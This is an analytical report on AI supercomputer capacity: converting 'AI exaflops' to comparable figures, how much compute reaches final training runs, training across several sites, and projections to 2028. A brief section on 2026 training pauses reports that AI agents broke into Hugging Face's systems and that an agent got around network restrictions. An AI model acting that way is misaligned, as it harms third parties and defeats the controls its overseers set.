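Precision does not explain every gap between the ranking and the AI sites. John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* puts the 64-bit peak of Colossus at about 6 exaflop/s, more than twice El Capitan's. Colossus might well have come first on HPL too if xAI had submitted a result.

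### Taking apart "AI exaflops"

The largest headline number for scientific machines is Nvidia's 4,500 exaflops of "AI performance" for more than 80 systems. Porter doesn't give a number format for that total, but the individual machines make it fairly clear:

1. The total that NVIDIA (2025) promised for Solstice and Equinox, a 4-bit figure, comes to 20 petaflop/s per chip.
2. Porter gives Horizon 80 exaflops at 4 bits from 4,000 chips, which is also 20 petaflop/s per chip.
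3. In the table of chip speeds above, the GB200 reaches 20 petaflop/s only at 4 bits and with sparsity. Its dense 4-bit speed is 10.

The total very probably assumes 4-bit numbers and counts skipped zeros, at least for the newer chips. Converting a GB200 figure to dense 16-bit terms means dividing it by eight, because going from 4 bits to 8, going from 8 bits to 16, and removing the skipped zeros each halve it. That turns 20 petaflops into 2.5, and would turn 4,500 exaflops into about 560.

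Dividing everything by eight is too harsh on older chips. JUPITER's 24,000 chips belong to the H100's generation, which can't calculate in 4 bits, so Nvidia presumably counted them at their sparse 8-bit speed of about 4 petaflop/s. For them the right divisor is four. A better estimate treats the known machines separately:

| Systems | Headline exaflops | Divisor | Dense 16-bit exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
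| Solstice and Equinox | 2,200 | 8 | 275 |
| Horizon | 80 | 8 | 10 |
| JUPITER | 95 (estimate) | 4 | 24 |
| All others | 2,125 | 4 to 8 | 266 to 531 |
| Total | 4,500 | – | 575 to 840 |

This assumes that Nvidia included Solstice and Equinox in its total. The true figure is probably near the bottom of the range or below it, because several of the other systems will use Vera Rubin chips. Their advertised 4-bit speed is 2.5 times that of the GB200, but their 16-bit speed may not have risen as much, in which case the right divisor for them is more than eight.

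At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, the 80-odd systems together equal between 575,000 and 840,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Stargate Abilene alone had 1,019,000 H100e running in November 2026, while much of Nvidia's total was still only planned.

Nvidia's total of 4,500 exaflops is not comparable to the TOP500 total, which was 14.99 exaflop/s when Nvidia published its figure. Nvidia's total is 300 times larger, but it is a theoretical 4-bit peak that counts skipped multiplications by zero and includes machines that had not been built. The TOP500 total is the speed its 500 machines reached on a 64-bit benchmark. The GB200's sparse 4-bit peak is 500 times its 64-bit peak, so if all the systems in Nvidia's total used this chip, their combined 64-bit peak would be about 9 exaflop/s, less than the TOP500 total.

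Porter makes a more careful comparison, between Solstice's 1,000 exaflops of "AI training compute" and about 650 exaflops for all the machines on the June 2025 TOP500. Those machines had a combined HPL score of only 13.84 exaflops, so Nvidia evidently converted their scores to something closer to its own measure. Porter's figure for Solstice works out to 10 petaflop/s per chip, half of what the press release implies. This matches both the GB200's sparse 8-bit speed and its dense 4-bit speed, but the 8-bit speed is more likely to be the one meant because the sentence is about training.

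Official statistics can have the same problem. China's "intelligent computing capacity" reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026). The newspaper notes that this measure differs from the TOP500's but doesn't name the number format. China had about 2.6 million H100e if the officials counted dense 16-bit speed, but about 324,000 if they counted as Nvidia did for Solstice.

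### What peak figures leave out

Two machines with the same peak speed can complete different amounts of training. The GB200 and the MI355X, for example, have nearly identical dense speeds in all three AI formats.

Memory speed can limit how much of a chip's computing power is used. A chip that can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes a second and perform 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second has to do more than 300 operations for every byte it reads, or it will sit idle part of the time. Multiplying large tables of numbers achieves this because the chip uses each number many times, while adding two tables doesn't because it uses each number only once.

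HPCG scores show how much waiting for data matters. Fugaku has a fifth of LineShine's HPL score but 73% of its HPCG score.

The other limit is memory capacity. AMD's MI355X has 288 gigabytes of memory and Nvidia's GB200 has 186. A common training method needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 16 terabytes. That would fill about 56 MI355X chips or 86 GB200 chips, not counting intermediate results.

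Nvidia has the better **network**. In its racks, 72 chips exchange data at 1.8 terabytes a second each, counting both directions. Traffic that leaves the rack goes through a port with about an eighteenth of that speed. Lux has equally fast ports, but its servers hold only eight chips, so any job that uses more than eight has to send data through them. Engineers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside a rack or server, which is easier with 72 chips than with eight.

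Failures matter more as machines grow. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours, or about six years. A machine with 4,000 chips then has a failure every 12.5 hours, and one with 100,000 chips has one every half hour. In ordinary training, all the chips depend on each other at every step, so one failure stops the run until the operators replace the chip and reload a saved copy of the model. If that takes five minutes, the smaller machine loses under 1% of its time and the larger one about a sixth. A machine with a million chips would have a failure every three minutes and could hardly make progress unless the rest of it could carry on without the broken chip.

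An analyst should check whether a utilisation figure already accounts for such interruptions. Some developers calculate utilisation only over the hours when the run was working, in which case the analyst has to subtract the lost time from the run's duration.

**Mixed hardware** can make a large part of a machine's peak performance useless for training, because the fast chips in a synchronised run have to wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that Colossus 1, which contains several types of chip, was too inefficient for training xAI's Grok models, and that Anthropic was using it for inference instead. On paper, the site's 276,000 H100e could perform 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The arrangement may also have a commercial reason, since xAI reportedly had more capacity there than Grok's users needed.

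**Software** affects how much of the hardware's speed a developer can reach without months of extra work. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips first. AMD's chips have some record at large scale, as models with a trillion parameters have been trained on Frontier, which uses an older generation. LineShine runs Chinese system software on Chinese processors, and its chief designer, Lu Yutong, told Global Times in November that her centre would work to strengthen the domestic software ecosystem. Until that work is further along, 40% utilisation is probably too optimistic for LineShine.

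## Estimating how much installed capacity goes into one training run

The 90-day results for Lux, El Capitan and Solstice assumed that one model had the whole machine. They are therefore upper bounds, and real runs are usually far below them. To estimate a real run, an analyst has to subtract:

1. chips that other people are using, or that serve a company's customers
2. time that developers spend on experiments instead of the final run
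3. time lost to failures, restarts and slow stretches
4. chips at other sites that the run can't use because the connection is too slow.

On a public machine, the first deduction tends to be the largest. At an AI company, it is usually the second.

### Sharing a public machine

The US Department of Energy awards most of the time on Frontier and Aurora to dozens of research projects through regular competitions. Each winning project gets an allotment of hours, and scheduling software starts its jobs when enough nodes are free. The Vanguard USA reported that about half of the hours on Lux go to AMD. One project can use a whole machine only if all the other projects stop, so long runs at full size are rare.

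Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, is a well-documented example. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre adapted the machine to train Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions. The main part of Alps has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a central processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. The staff divide the machine into separate platforms for simulation, weather and climate work, and machine learning. They still move nodes between platforms by hand, by changing labels in the configuration.

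The machine-learning platform was temporarily enlarged to meet the release deadline for Apertus. Even then, the largest model trained on at most 4,096 chips, or 38% of the total.

The next version of Apertus used less of the machine. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that its larger model ran on 512 nodes, or 2,048 chips, and that another project used the whole machine for about two weeks. But at 40% utilisation, all 10,752 chips would perform only about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in two weeks, less than the first large Apertus model needed.

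### What the Apertus models used

That first large model has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), puts the training compute at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb, six FLOP per parameter per token, gives almost the same result, 6 × 7 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, or 6% of what the GH200 chips can supply in a year. This figure leaves out failures, downtime and a slow early period. With a working setup and realistic overheads, the team estimated that the same training would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips. The deductions for sharing the machine and for lost time are then easy to calculate:

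| Assumption | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| All 10,752 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 4,096 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 4,096 chips for 90 days, as the team estimated | 6.7 × 10^24 |

The result is a fifth of the upper bound. Sharing the machine accounts for a factor of 2.6, and lower utilisation (21% over the 90 days) for a factor of 1.9.

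When everything worked, each chip processed about 723 tokens a second, which is roughly a third of its peak speed. At that rate, 4,096 chips would finish in 59 days, so about a month of the 90 days is overhead. Coles and colleagues describe several faults that cost the team time:

- A bug in the Linux kernel frequently crashed nodes during long jobs.
- Cached files stayed in GPU memory and left too little room for the model.
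- A faulty Nvidia software library made large jobs almost certain to crash at startup.
- Other users' jobs slowed the shared storage, so identical runs went at different speeds until the team moved its data to faster drives.

A company with its own training cluster would mostly avoid the last of these. The others could occur anywhere, and the startup crashes became more likely as jobs got larger.

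The team saved a copy of the model every 250 steps so that a crash would erase only the work done since the last copy. Each step processed up to 16.8 million tokens and took about 5.7 seconds at full scale, so the run lost at most about 24 minutes of work per crash, plus the time to restart.

For Apertus 1.5, the earlier models were trained further, the 70-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion more tokens and the 8-billion-parameter version on 4 trillion more. By the same rule of thumb, the two runs required 8.4 × 10^23 and 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP. At the speeds the two teams measured, they would together take just under a million GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues report an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours. If all of it was for Apertus 1.5, the two runs would have used about a tenth, leaving the rest for experiments, later training stages and lost time.

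Frontier runs are much larger. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 74 times as much as the large Apertus model. If the whole GH200 part of Alps ran for a full year at the efficiency of the main Apertus run, it would supply only about a fifth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

### How companies divide their compute

Companies can give their own training runs priority, but they also need compute to serve customers and run experiments. OpenAI's spending in 2024 shows how small a share of compute the final training run can use. OpenAI owned few AI chips that year, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it had. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released or published between April 2024 and March 2025, excluding earlier trial runs.

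These final runs cost about $500 million, or 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute for research and development (R&D). The other 90% went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and other R&D work. The total is uncertain, because another Epoch AI article puts the reported R&D spending for 2024 at $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research. If those two figures are the whole total, the share of final runs would be about 12%.

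Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, checked whether this pattern holds at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the training compute of the companies' released models and converted it into dollars by assuming a utilisation rate and a price per GPU-hour. Because companies pay for training some months before a release, Denain and Wu compared each period's spending with the models released a quarter later.

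| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (October 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (July 2024 to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to about 12%. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, so data from three companies isn't enough to confirm or reject it.

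These are shares of spending. Final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Suppose a company uses 10% of its chip-hours for final runs at 40% utilisation and the rest for experiments at 20%. The final runs then account for 18% of the FLOP.

Newer figures come from Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of this went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier. Free users accounted for up to 7%. The published figures don't break down the remaining 66% or more, which covers training, research and Anthropic's own use of its Claude models.

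Anthropic's figures for 2025 are similar. Epoch AI, using press reports, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a 60/40 split. These add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.33 billion total for compute and infrastructure in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, so the press reports were probably about right.

None of these sources shows how much compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scored well. Epoch AI counts reinforcement learning as part of a released model's final run. A chip-hour of reinforcement learning yields fewer FLOP than a chip-hour of pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), because the model spends much of the time generating answers. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning,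 they give 5 to 20% in their main text but 1 to 10% in their appendix.

### From a fleet to a run

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. The shares above allow a rough estimate of how much of that capacity would reach final runs over a year:

1. The fleet provides 1.7 million × 8,760 hours, or 14.9 billion H100e-hours.
2. If two thirds go to R&D, as at Anthropic in early 2026, that leaves 9.9 billion.
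3. If a tenth of those go to final runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, that leaves 990 million.
4. At 40% utilisation, each hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, for a total of 1.4 × 10^27.

The final runs get 7% of the fleet's time. If one model took half of that, its training compute would be about 7 × 10^26 FLOP, a little more than the estimate for Grok 4. If half of the final runs' time went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the total for all models would fall to about 9 × 10^26 FLOP.

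The estimate combines shares from two companies and three years, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. OpenAI's fleet probably also grew a lot during 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Final training can fill an entire site for three months even if the developer spends most of its annual compute on other things. If OpenAI did all its final training in a single 90-day period, the same 990 million hours would occupy about 460,000 H100e. That is more than the roughly 370,000 at Fairwater Atlanta, its largest known site at the time, in October 2025.

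### Actual runs and the capacity available for them

More installed capacity doesn't always lead to larger runs. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation of GPT.

The likely reason is that OpenAI had found a way to improve its models with less compute. Reinforcement learning on a smaller model was giving large gains, and scaling it up on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to again use more compute than its predecessor, partly because OpenAI's available compute was growing faster than its training runs.

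Grok 4 is easier to compare with a specific machine. Between the opening of Colossus in September 2024 and Grok 4's release in July 2025, the site could have performed about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Grok 4's training is estimated to have used about a third of that. The rest may have gone to other models, experiments and users, or xAI may not have reached 40% utilisation.

For the closed models of 2026, the size of the largest site sets an upper limit for a run on one campus. The table uses Epoch AI's capacity estimates and assumes, as before, a run of 90 days at 40% utilisation in 16-bit precision:

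| Start of run | Largest site | H100e | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 0.6 |
| February 2025 | Colossus | 200,000 | 6.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 2.9 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.3 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 6.9 |
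| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 4.6 × 10^27 | 9.2 |

A model's compute limit comes from the row for the date its training started, which may be half a year before its release. For example, a model released in September 2026 after a 90-day run and two months of testing would have started training in April. Its limit would be about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, even though Colossus 2 was much larger by September.

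This lag matters more for companies that are growing quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is increasing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole first half of the year. At that rate, a company's spending six months earlier was half as large.

Actual runs in 2026 were probably well below these limits. Developers share some of the largest sites, such as Colossus 2 (used by SpaceX, Anthropic and Cursor), and much of any site's time goes to serving customers and running experiments. A developer could still exceed the limits by training for longer, using 8-bit precision or combining several sites.

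### Training across several sites

The simplest way to use two sites is to put a full copy of the model at each and give each copy half the examples. At the end of every step, the sites must combine their results by exchanging one number per parameter. For the large Apertus model, at 16 bits per number, that is 140 gigabytes.

The Swiss centre's external connection carries 400 gigabits a second, so sending 140 gigabytes would take about 2.8 seconds. A step took 5.7 seconds, and the chips can do some of their calculations during the transfer. Splitting that run between two sites with such a connection would have been slower but feasible. A model with a trillion parameters would need 40 seconds per exchange. To cut that to 5.7 seconds, the sites would need seven such connections, all reserved for the training run.

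Distance is a separate problem, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. That delay hardly matters if chips exchange data once per step. But engineers also split the calculations within each layer of a large model between chips, which then exchange data several times per layer. With 80 layers and four exchanges in each, a distance of 1,000 kilometres would add 1.6 seconds to every step. It would often add much more, because chips usually process a step's examples in several small groups and repeat the exchanges for each group. The Apertus team kept this traffic inside single nodes of four chips.

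Even on one campus, communication slows large runs. Coles and colleagues found that many small exchanges, each with a fixed delay, were slowing Apertus's training, so they combined these into fewer, larger ones. After this and other fixes, 4,096 chips still ran at only about 80% of the efficiency of a small group when tokens per step stayed the same. Increasing tokens per step keeps the chips busier, but beyond some point the extra tokens improve the model very little.

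Sites can also train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. This reduces the traffic by the same factor, but the copies of the model diverge, and the combined model may learn less from each FLOP. Researchers have mostly tested this method on models far smaller than frontier ones.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Some sites can generate and score answers while another updates the model and periodically sends them new copies. If reinforcement learning becomes a larger share of training, the size of a single campus will matter less.

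Companies already train across sites. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had pre-trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres at once. That November, Microsoft described its Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin as parts of one system, connected by dedicated fibre. Neither company said in these statements how much efficiency it loses by splitting work between sites. In Epoch AI's June 2026 data, the Wisconsin site had about 450,000 H100e, so adding it to Atlanta's 769,000 would increase the capacity for one run by almost 60% before any losses.

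A training run can be no larger than the developer's fleet. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e, 4.6 times the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta. If a third of the fleet had to keep serving customers, a run on the rest could have been about three times as large as one in Atlanta, provided that every site had suitable chips and fast connections. Pilz and colleagues expect companies to train across sites more often, because several gigawatts of power are harder to find in one place than spread across several.

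### Pauses in 2026

Developers sometimes choose not to use the chips they have for training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until August 28. In September, it paused training on its most capable models again after an agent in a training run got around network restrictions.

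Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Demand for Claude exceeded the company's available compute at the time, so it could use any chips freed by the delay to serve customers. Satellite images and chip counts can't detect such a pause because the equipment stays in place.

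## Projecting capacity forward and checking what limits it

In November 2026, the largest campus could perform about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a standard 90-day run. To estimate the same figure for the end of 2028, an analyst can extend the past trend, add up the announced sites, or work out how much power, money and how many chips will be available. Extending the trend gives a largest site of about 17.5 million H100e, compared with 4 or 5 million based on the announced sites.

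### Extending the trend

At the recent rate of one doubling every seven months, capacity would double 3.6 times in the 25 months from the end of November 2026 to the end of 2028. That would multiply Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e by about 12.

The projection depends heavily on the growth rate. At the 2.5 times a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, the largest site would reach 10 million H100e instead of 17.5 million. Epoch AI got rates from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year by varying its data, and at those two rates the site would reach 8 million or 44 million.

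A site of 17.5 million H100e would need about 8 gigawatts of IT power, even with chips as efficient as those planned for Meta's next large site. The slower trend in record power gives a similar figure for the same date, 7 gigawatts, so the two trends are at least consistent.

The same method works for the world's total capacity, which was roughly 34 million H100e in early December 2026. If that total also kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 400 million H100e by the end of 2028.

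### Grading the best-known projection for 2030

Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16 bits. It would have two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion, and would need 9 gigawatts of power. They also gave values for the years in between, and the first of these are now due:

| | Projected for June 2026 | Colossus 2 in June 2026 |
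|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 5 × 10^20 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| Chips | 300,000 | 440,000 |
| Total power (MW) | 600 | About 1,200 |

The projection was too low on all three. By November 2026, annual 2.5-fold growth from Colossus's 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s would have given about 9 × 10^20, while Colossus 2 had about 1.5 × 10^21, or 1.6 times as much. But Pilz and colleagues projected a single system, and Colossus 2 is a campus that three companies share. If less than about 60% of its chips can work on one job, the projection was too high.

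The four parts of the 2030 projection don't look equally good:

- **Speed.** This is plausible. A site with 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2028, which is what the announced plans suggest after a delay, would reach 20 million around November 2030 at 2.5-fold annual growth.
- **Chips.** Two million is probably too few. Each chip would need a dense 16-bit speed of 10^16 FLOP/s, four times that of the GB200. If the number of chips grows by a factor of 1.6 a year from the 440,000 at Colossus 2, it will reach 2.9 million.
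- **Cost.** The estimate of $200 billion excludes buildings, for which Pilz and colleagues add about $90 billion. Arkady Volozh, who runs the cloud company Nebius, said in September 2026 that 5 gigawatts would require about $250 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays*. At that price, 9 gigawatts would cost $450 billion.
- **Power.** The largest site planned for 2028 would need nearly 3 gigawatts in total, against the 2 gigawatts projected for that year. It would still have to triple in two years to reach 9.

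If capacity starts at the size of Colossus 2 and doubles every seven months, it would reach the speed projected for 2030 in early 2029, about 16 months sooner. If it grows 5.1 times a year, it would reach that speed in mid-2028, and if it grows 2.3 times a year, in January 2030.

Two years of records are weak evidence for such a fast rate. The records came from only five sites, three of which held the record more than once, so they reflect a few building decisions. A record is also more likely than other data points to be an overestimate, because a site is more likely to be listed as the largest if its size is overestimated. And the series starts with the launch of the first Colossus, when the AI investment boom had just begun to deliver finished data centres. Growth is likely to be faster from that point than it is later.

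Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown in its data on power, where the record grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. Three sites due in 2028 would each have about half the power that the trend predicts. When the analysts fitted one line to the six past records and another to the five projected ones, the second grew by a factor of only 1.5 a year. The two lines scored better than a single line on a statistical measure that penalises extra complexity. The analysts still call this "at most weak evidence" of a slowdown, since both samples are small.

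### Adding up the announced sites

Builders take nearly two years to turn empty land into a working data centre, so most of the very large sites that could open by the end of 2028 should be visible by now. The table combines planned sizes from Epoch AI's different datasets and adds eight months to each date, as in the rule for late laboratory machines that use chips already on sale:

| Site | Owner | Planned IT power (MW) | Planned H100e (millions) | Due | With eight months' delay |
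|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceX | 1,531 | 1.8 | February 2027 | October 2027 |
| Hyperion | Meta | 1,632 | 3.7 | January 2028 | September 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 | 1.7 | March 2028 | November 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | 4 to 5 (estimate) | May 2028 | January 2029 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | 4.6 | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |

The New Mexico figure comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). The range for Fairwater Wisconsin assumes that Microsoft fills the rest of the site with chips about as efficient as those at Hyperion or New Mexico.

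If everything opens on time, the largest site at the end of 2028 will have 4 to 5 million H100e. With the delay, the largest will be Hyperion, with 3.7 million. A 90-day run at Hyperion at 40% utilisation would reach 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP, 2.5 times what Colossus 2 could do in November 2026. Another candidate for the largest site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to have 3.5 million H100e by November 2027 but seems to be running late.

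The Iowa site is one of several that allow a check on these dates. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed six sites that were due to have more than 700,000 H100e by the end of November:

- Colossus 2, Stargate Abilene and Fairwater Atlanta had reached their planned sizes by then.
- New Carlisle had too, but Epoch AI had moved the date of its expansion from June to October.
- Meta's Prometheus was due to have a million H100e by October. It had 770,000 at the end of November, hardly more than in May.
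- The Iowa site was due to have 990,000 by mid-November but wasn't among the five largest sites, so it presumably had fewer than 769,000.

The six sites together had roughly 80 to 90% of their planned capacity, excluding the extra building at Colossus 2. These forecasts were for less than six months ahead, and forecasts for 2028 will almost certainly be less accurate.

In the June data, the covered sites total about 12 million H100e at the end of November 2026 and 29 million by April 2028. An analyst has to remove a test entry that duplicates Google's Omaha site before adding up the capacities. An eight-month delay would postpone reaching 29 million to the end of 2028. If capacity in the rest of the world grew at the same rate, the world would then have about 80 million H100e.

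Five more Stargate sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, are due in late 2028 with a combined 16.8 million H100e. If they and all the others opened on time, the same method would give a world total of about 130 million H100e. Both totals leave out unannounced sites. This omission matters most for smaller data centres, which can still be planned and opened before the end of 2028.

### How much cancellations remove

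Relae, a company that tracks opposition to data centres, counted 16 American projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's estimate that the 16 projects represented $64 billion of planned investment. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

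Other counts are larger because they also include delays. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first quarter, according to the Warrington College of Business. RegLayer, a regulatory intelligence firm, looked only at the largest projects and counted 47 delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026 by October. An analyst can't combine these three counts into one series to show a trend.

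None of the counts includes the lost power, but we can estimate it from an older count. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* reports 25 cancellations totaling 4.7 gigawatts, an average of 188 megawatts each. At that average, the 16 projects of the third quarter would total about 3 gigawatts. If cancellations continued at $64 billion a quarter until the end of 2028, they would remove about $580 billion. That is about 6% of the $10 trillion that the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to spend on AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032.

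In October, analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, were much more pessimistic and considered only about 35% of the planned American projects credible, Hindustan Times reported. The two estimates differ because they apply to different lists. Anyone can propose a data centre, and developers often propose the same one in several places before choosing, so Bernstein's 65% discount may be right for a list of announcements. Epoch AI generally adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion is reasonably likely, so a 5 to 10% discount for cancellations seems enough for its data. That would lower the delayed world total from 80 million H100e to between 72 and 76 million.

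Some individual cases from 2026 show what a cancellation can mean:

- OpenAI gave up a plan to expand Stargate Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site, so the project changed hands and no capacity was lost.
- Microsoft pulled out of a £2 billion site in Loughton, England, that the British company Nscale was building. Rzeczpospolita's *AI miała być żyłą złota* reports that its grid connection, due at the end of 2026, might not come until the 2030s.
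- In November, Microsoft reportedly declined an option to expand another Nscale site, in Ward County, Texas, from 240 to about 500 megawatts. The account comes from Sputnik's *Microsoft Scraps Plans to Expand Texas Data Center Project* (2026), a Russian state outlet that was relaying an unnamed newspaper.

Delays probably affect more capacity than cancellations do. Sightline Climate, a data firm, estimated in February 2026 that up to half of the data centres due worldwide that year could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of being built. Because construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, most of that capacity could not have opened in 2026.

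### Power

S&P Global expected American data centres of all kinds to need 82.3 gigawatts from utilities in 2026, 18 gigawatts (28%) more than in 2025. If utilities could add the same amount in each of 2027 and 2028, and all of it went to AI, the 36 gigawatts would support about 76 million H100e. This assumes 2,100 H100e per megawatt of total power, the efficiency Epoch AI expects at the later Stargate sites.

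Builders can save time, at a higher cost, by generating their own power instead of waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will have gas plants, mainly to avoid that wait. Builders don't always have a choice, because regulators have refused grid connections to some projects that couldn't supply their own electricity.

Permission to build is also becoming harder to get. Financial Times research found that more than 1,000 American communities had tried to impose moratoriums or other restrictions in 2026. Texas had looked like the safest state. CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* reported no cancellations there linked to local opposition in 2025. But Texas paused data-centre approvals in August 2026, and in November it elected a Democratic governor. Newly elected Democratic governors have called for an immediate moratorium on construction,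 according to Sputnik.

Three Stargate sites are in Texas. A pause on approvals should have little effect on buildings that already have permits, so it would mainly affect capacity due after 2028, unless the sites under construction still need approval for later phases.

Power is probably the tightest limit on a single site. The largest supply any builder is known to be arranging is the 2,263 megawatts of IT power at Fairwater Wisconsin, which would support 5 to 6 million H100e if the site used only the most efficient chips planned for 2028. This estimate isn't independent of the count of announced sites, since both start from what builders have arranged. But a builder who decided in early 2027 to go far beyond 2.3 gigawatts would have less than two years to find the electricity.

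### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs stacks of very fast memory next to its processor. Manufacturers join the two on a shared base in a step called advanced packaging. Few companies can make the memory or do the packaging at scale, so a shortage of either can delay production even when there are enough processors. CNews' *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026) reports that AI spending has caused a memory shortage that has hurt even Apple.

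Chip sales give a rough limit on new capacity. Chip makers sold about 5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, assuming the difference between the two totals in Epoch AI's sales database covers exactly that quarter. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI chips made annually could grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 each year. Applied to those sales, the slower rate gives about 70 million H100e for 2027 and 2028 combined, and the faster rate about 180 million. Newer chips do more calculations each, which would raise both figures. However, the estimate predates the memory shortage, so the slower rate is safer for planning.

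Pilz and colleagues calculated that a two-million-chip supercomputer would take between 1% and 27% of the world's chip production in 2030. Chip supply is therefore more likely to limit the world's total capacity than to limit the size of the largest site, because that site's owner can outbid other buyers.

### Money

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $745 billion on data centres, chips and other computing capacity in 2026, according to CNews. At Nebius's price of $50 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 15 gigawatts a year. Two more years of the same spending would add 30 gigawatts, or 63 million H100 equivalents.

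This leaves out other buyers, such as Oracle, SpaceX and the Chinese companies, and it assumes the four don't raise their budgets. But they have less room to raise them than before. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of these four and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. To spend more than they bring in, they have to use savings, borrow or sell shares.

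Smaller builders are in a worse position. Investors sold the debt of AI infrastructure companies in October, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by almost a quarter within a week. Nebius had raised only about a fifth of the $250 billion it needs. In August, Nscale had 25,000 of its nearly 500,000 planned advanced chips running, and Anthropic can cancel a $45 billion contract if Nscale misses its deadlines.

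SB Energy is the company to watch because it is building the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, which has a planned capacity of 2.5 million H100e. Hindustan Times reports that the company needs $174 billion to meet its commitments, has never completed a data centre, and has postponed its stock market listing.

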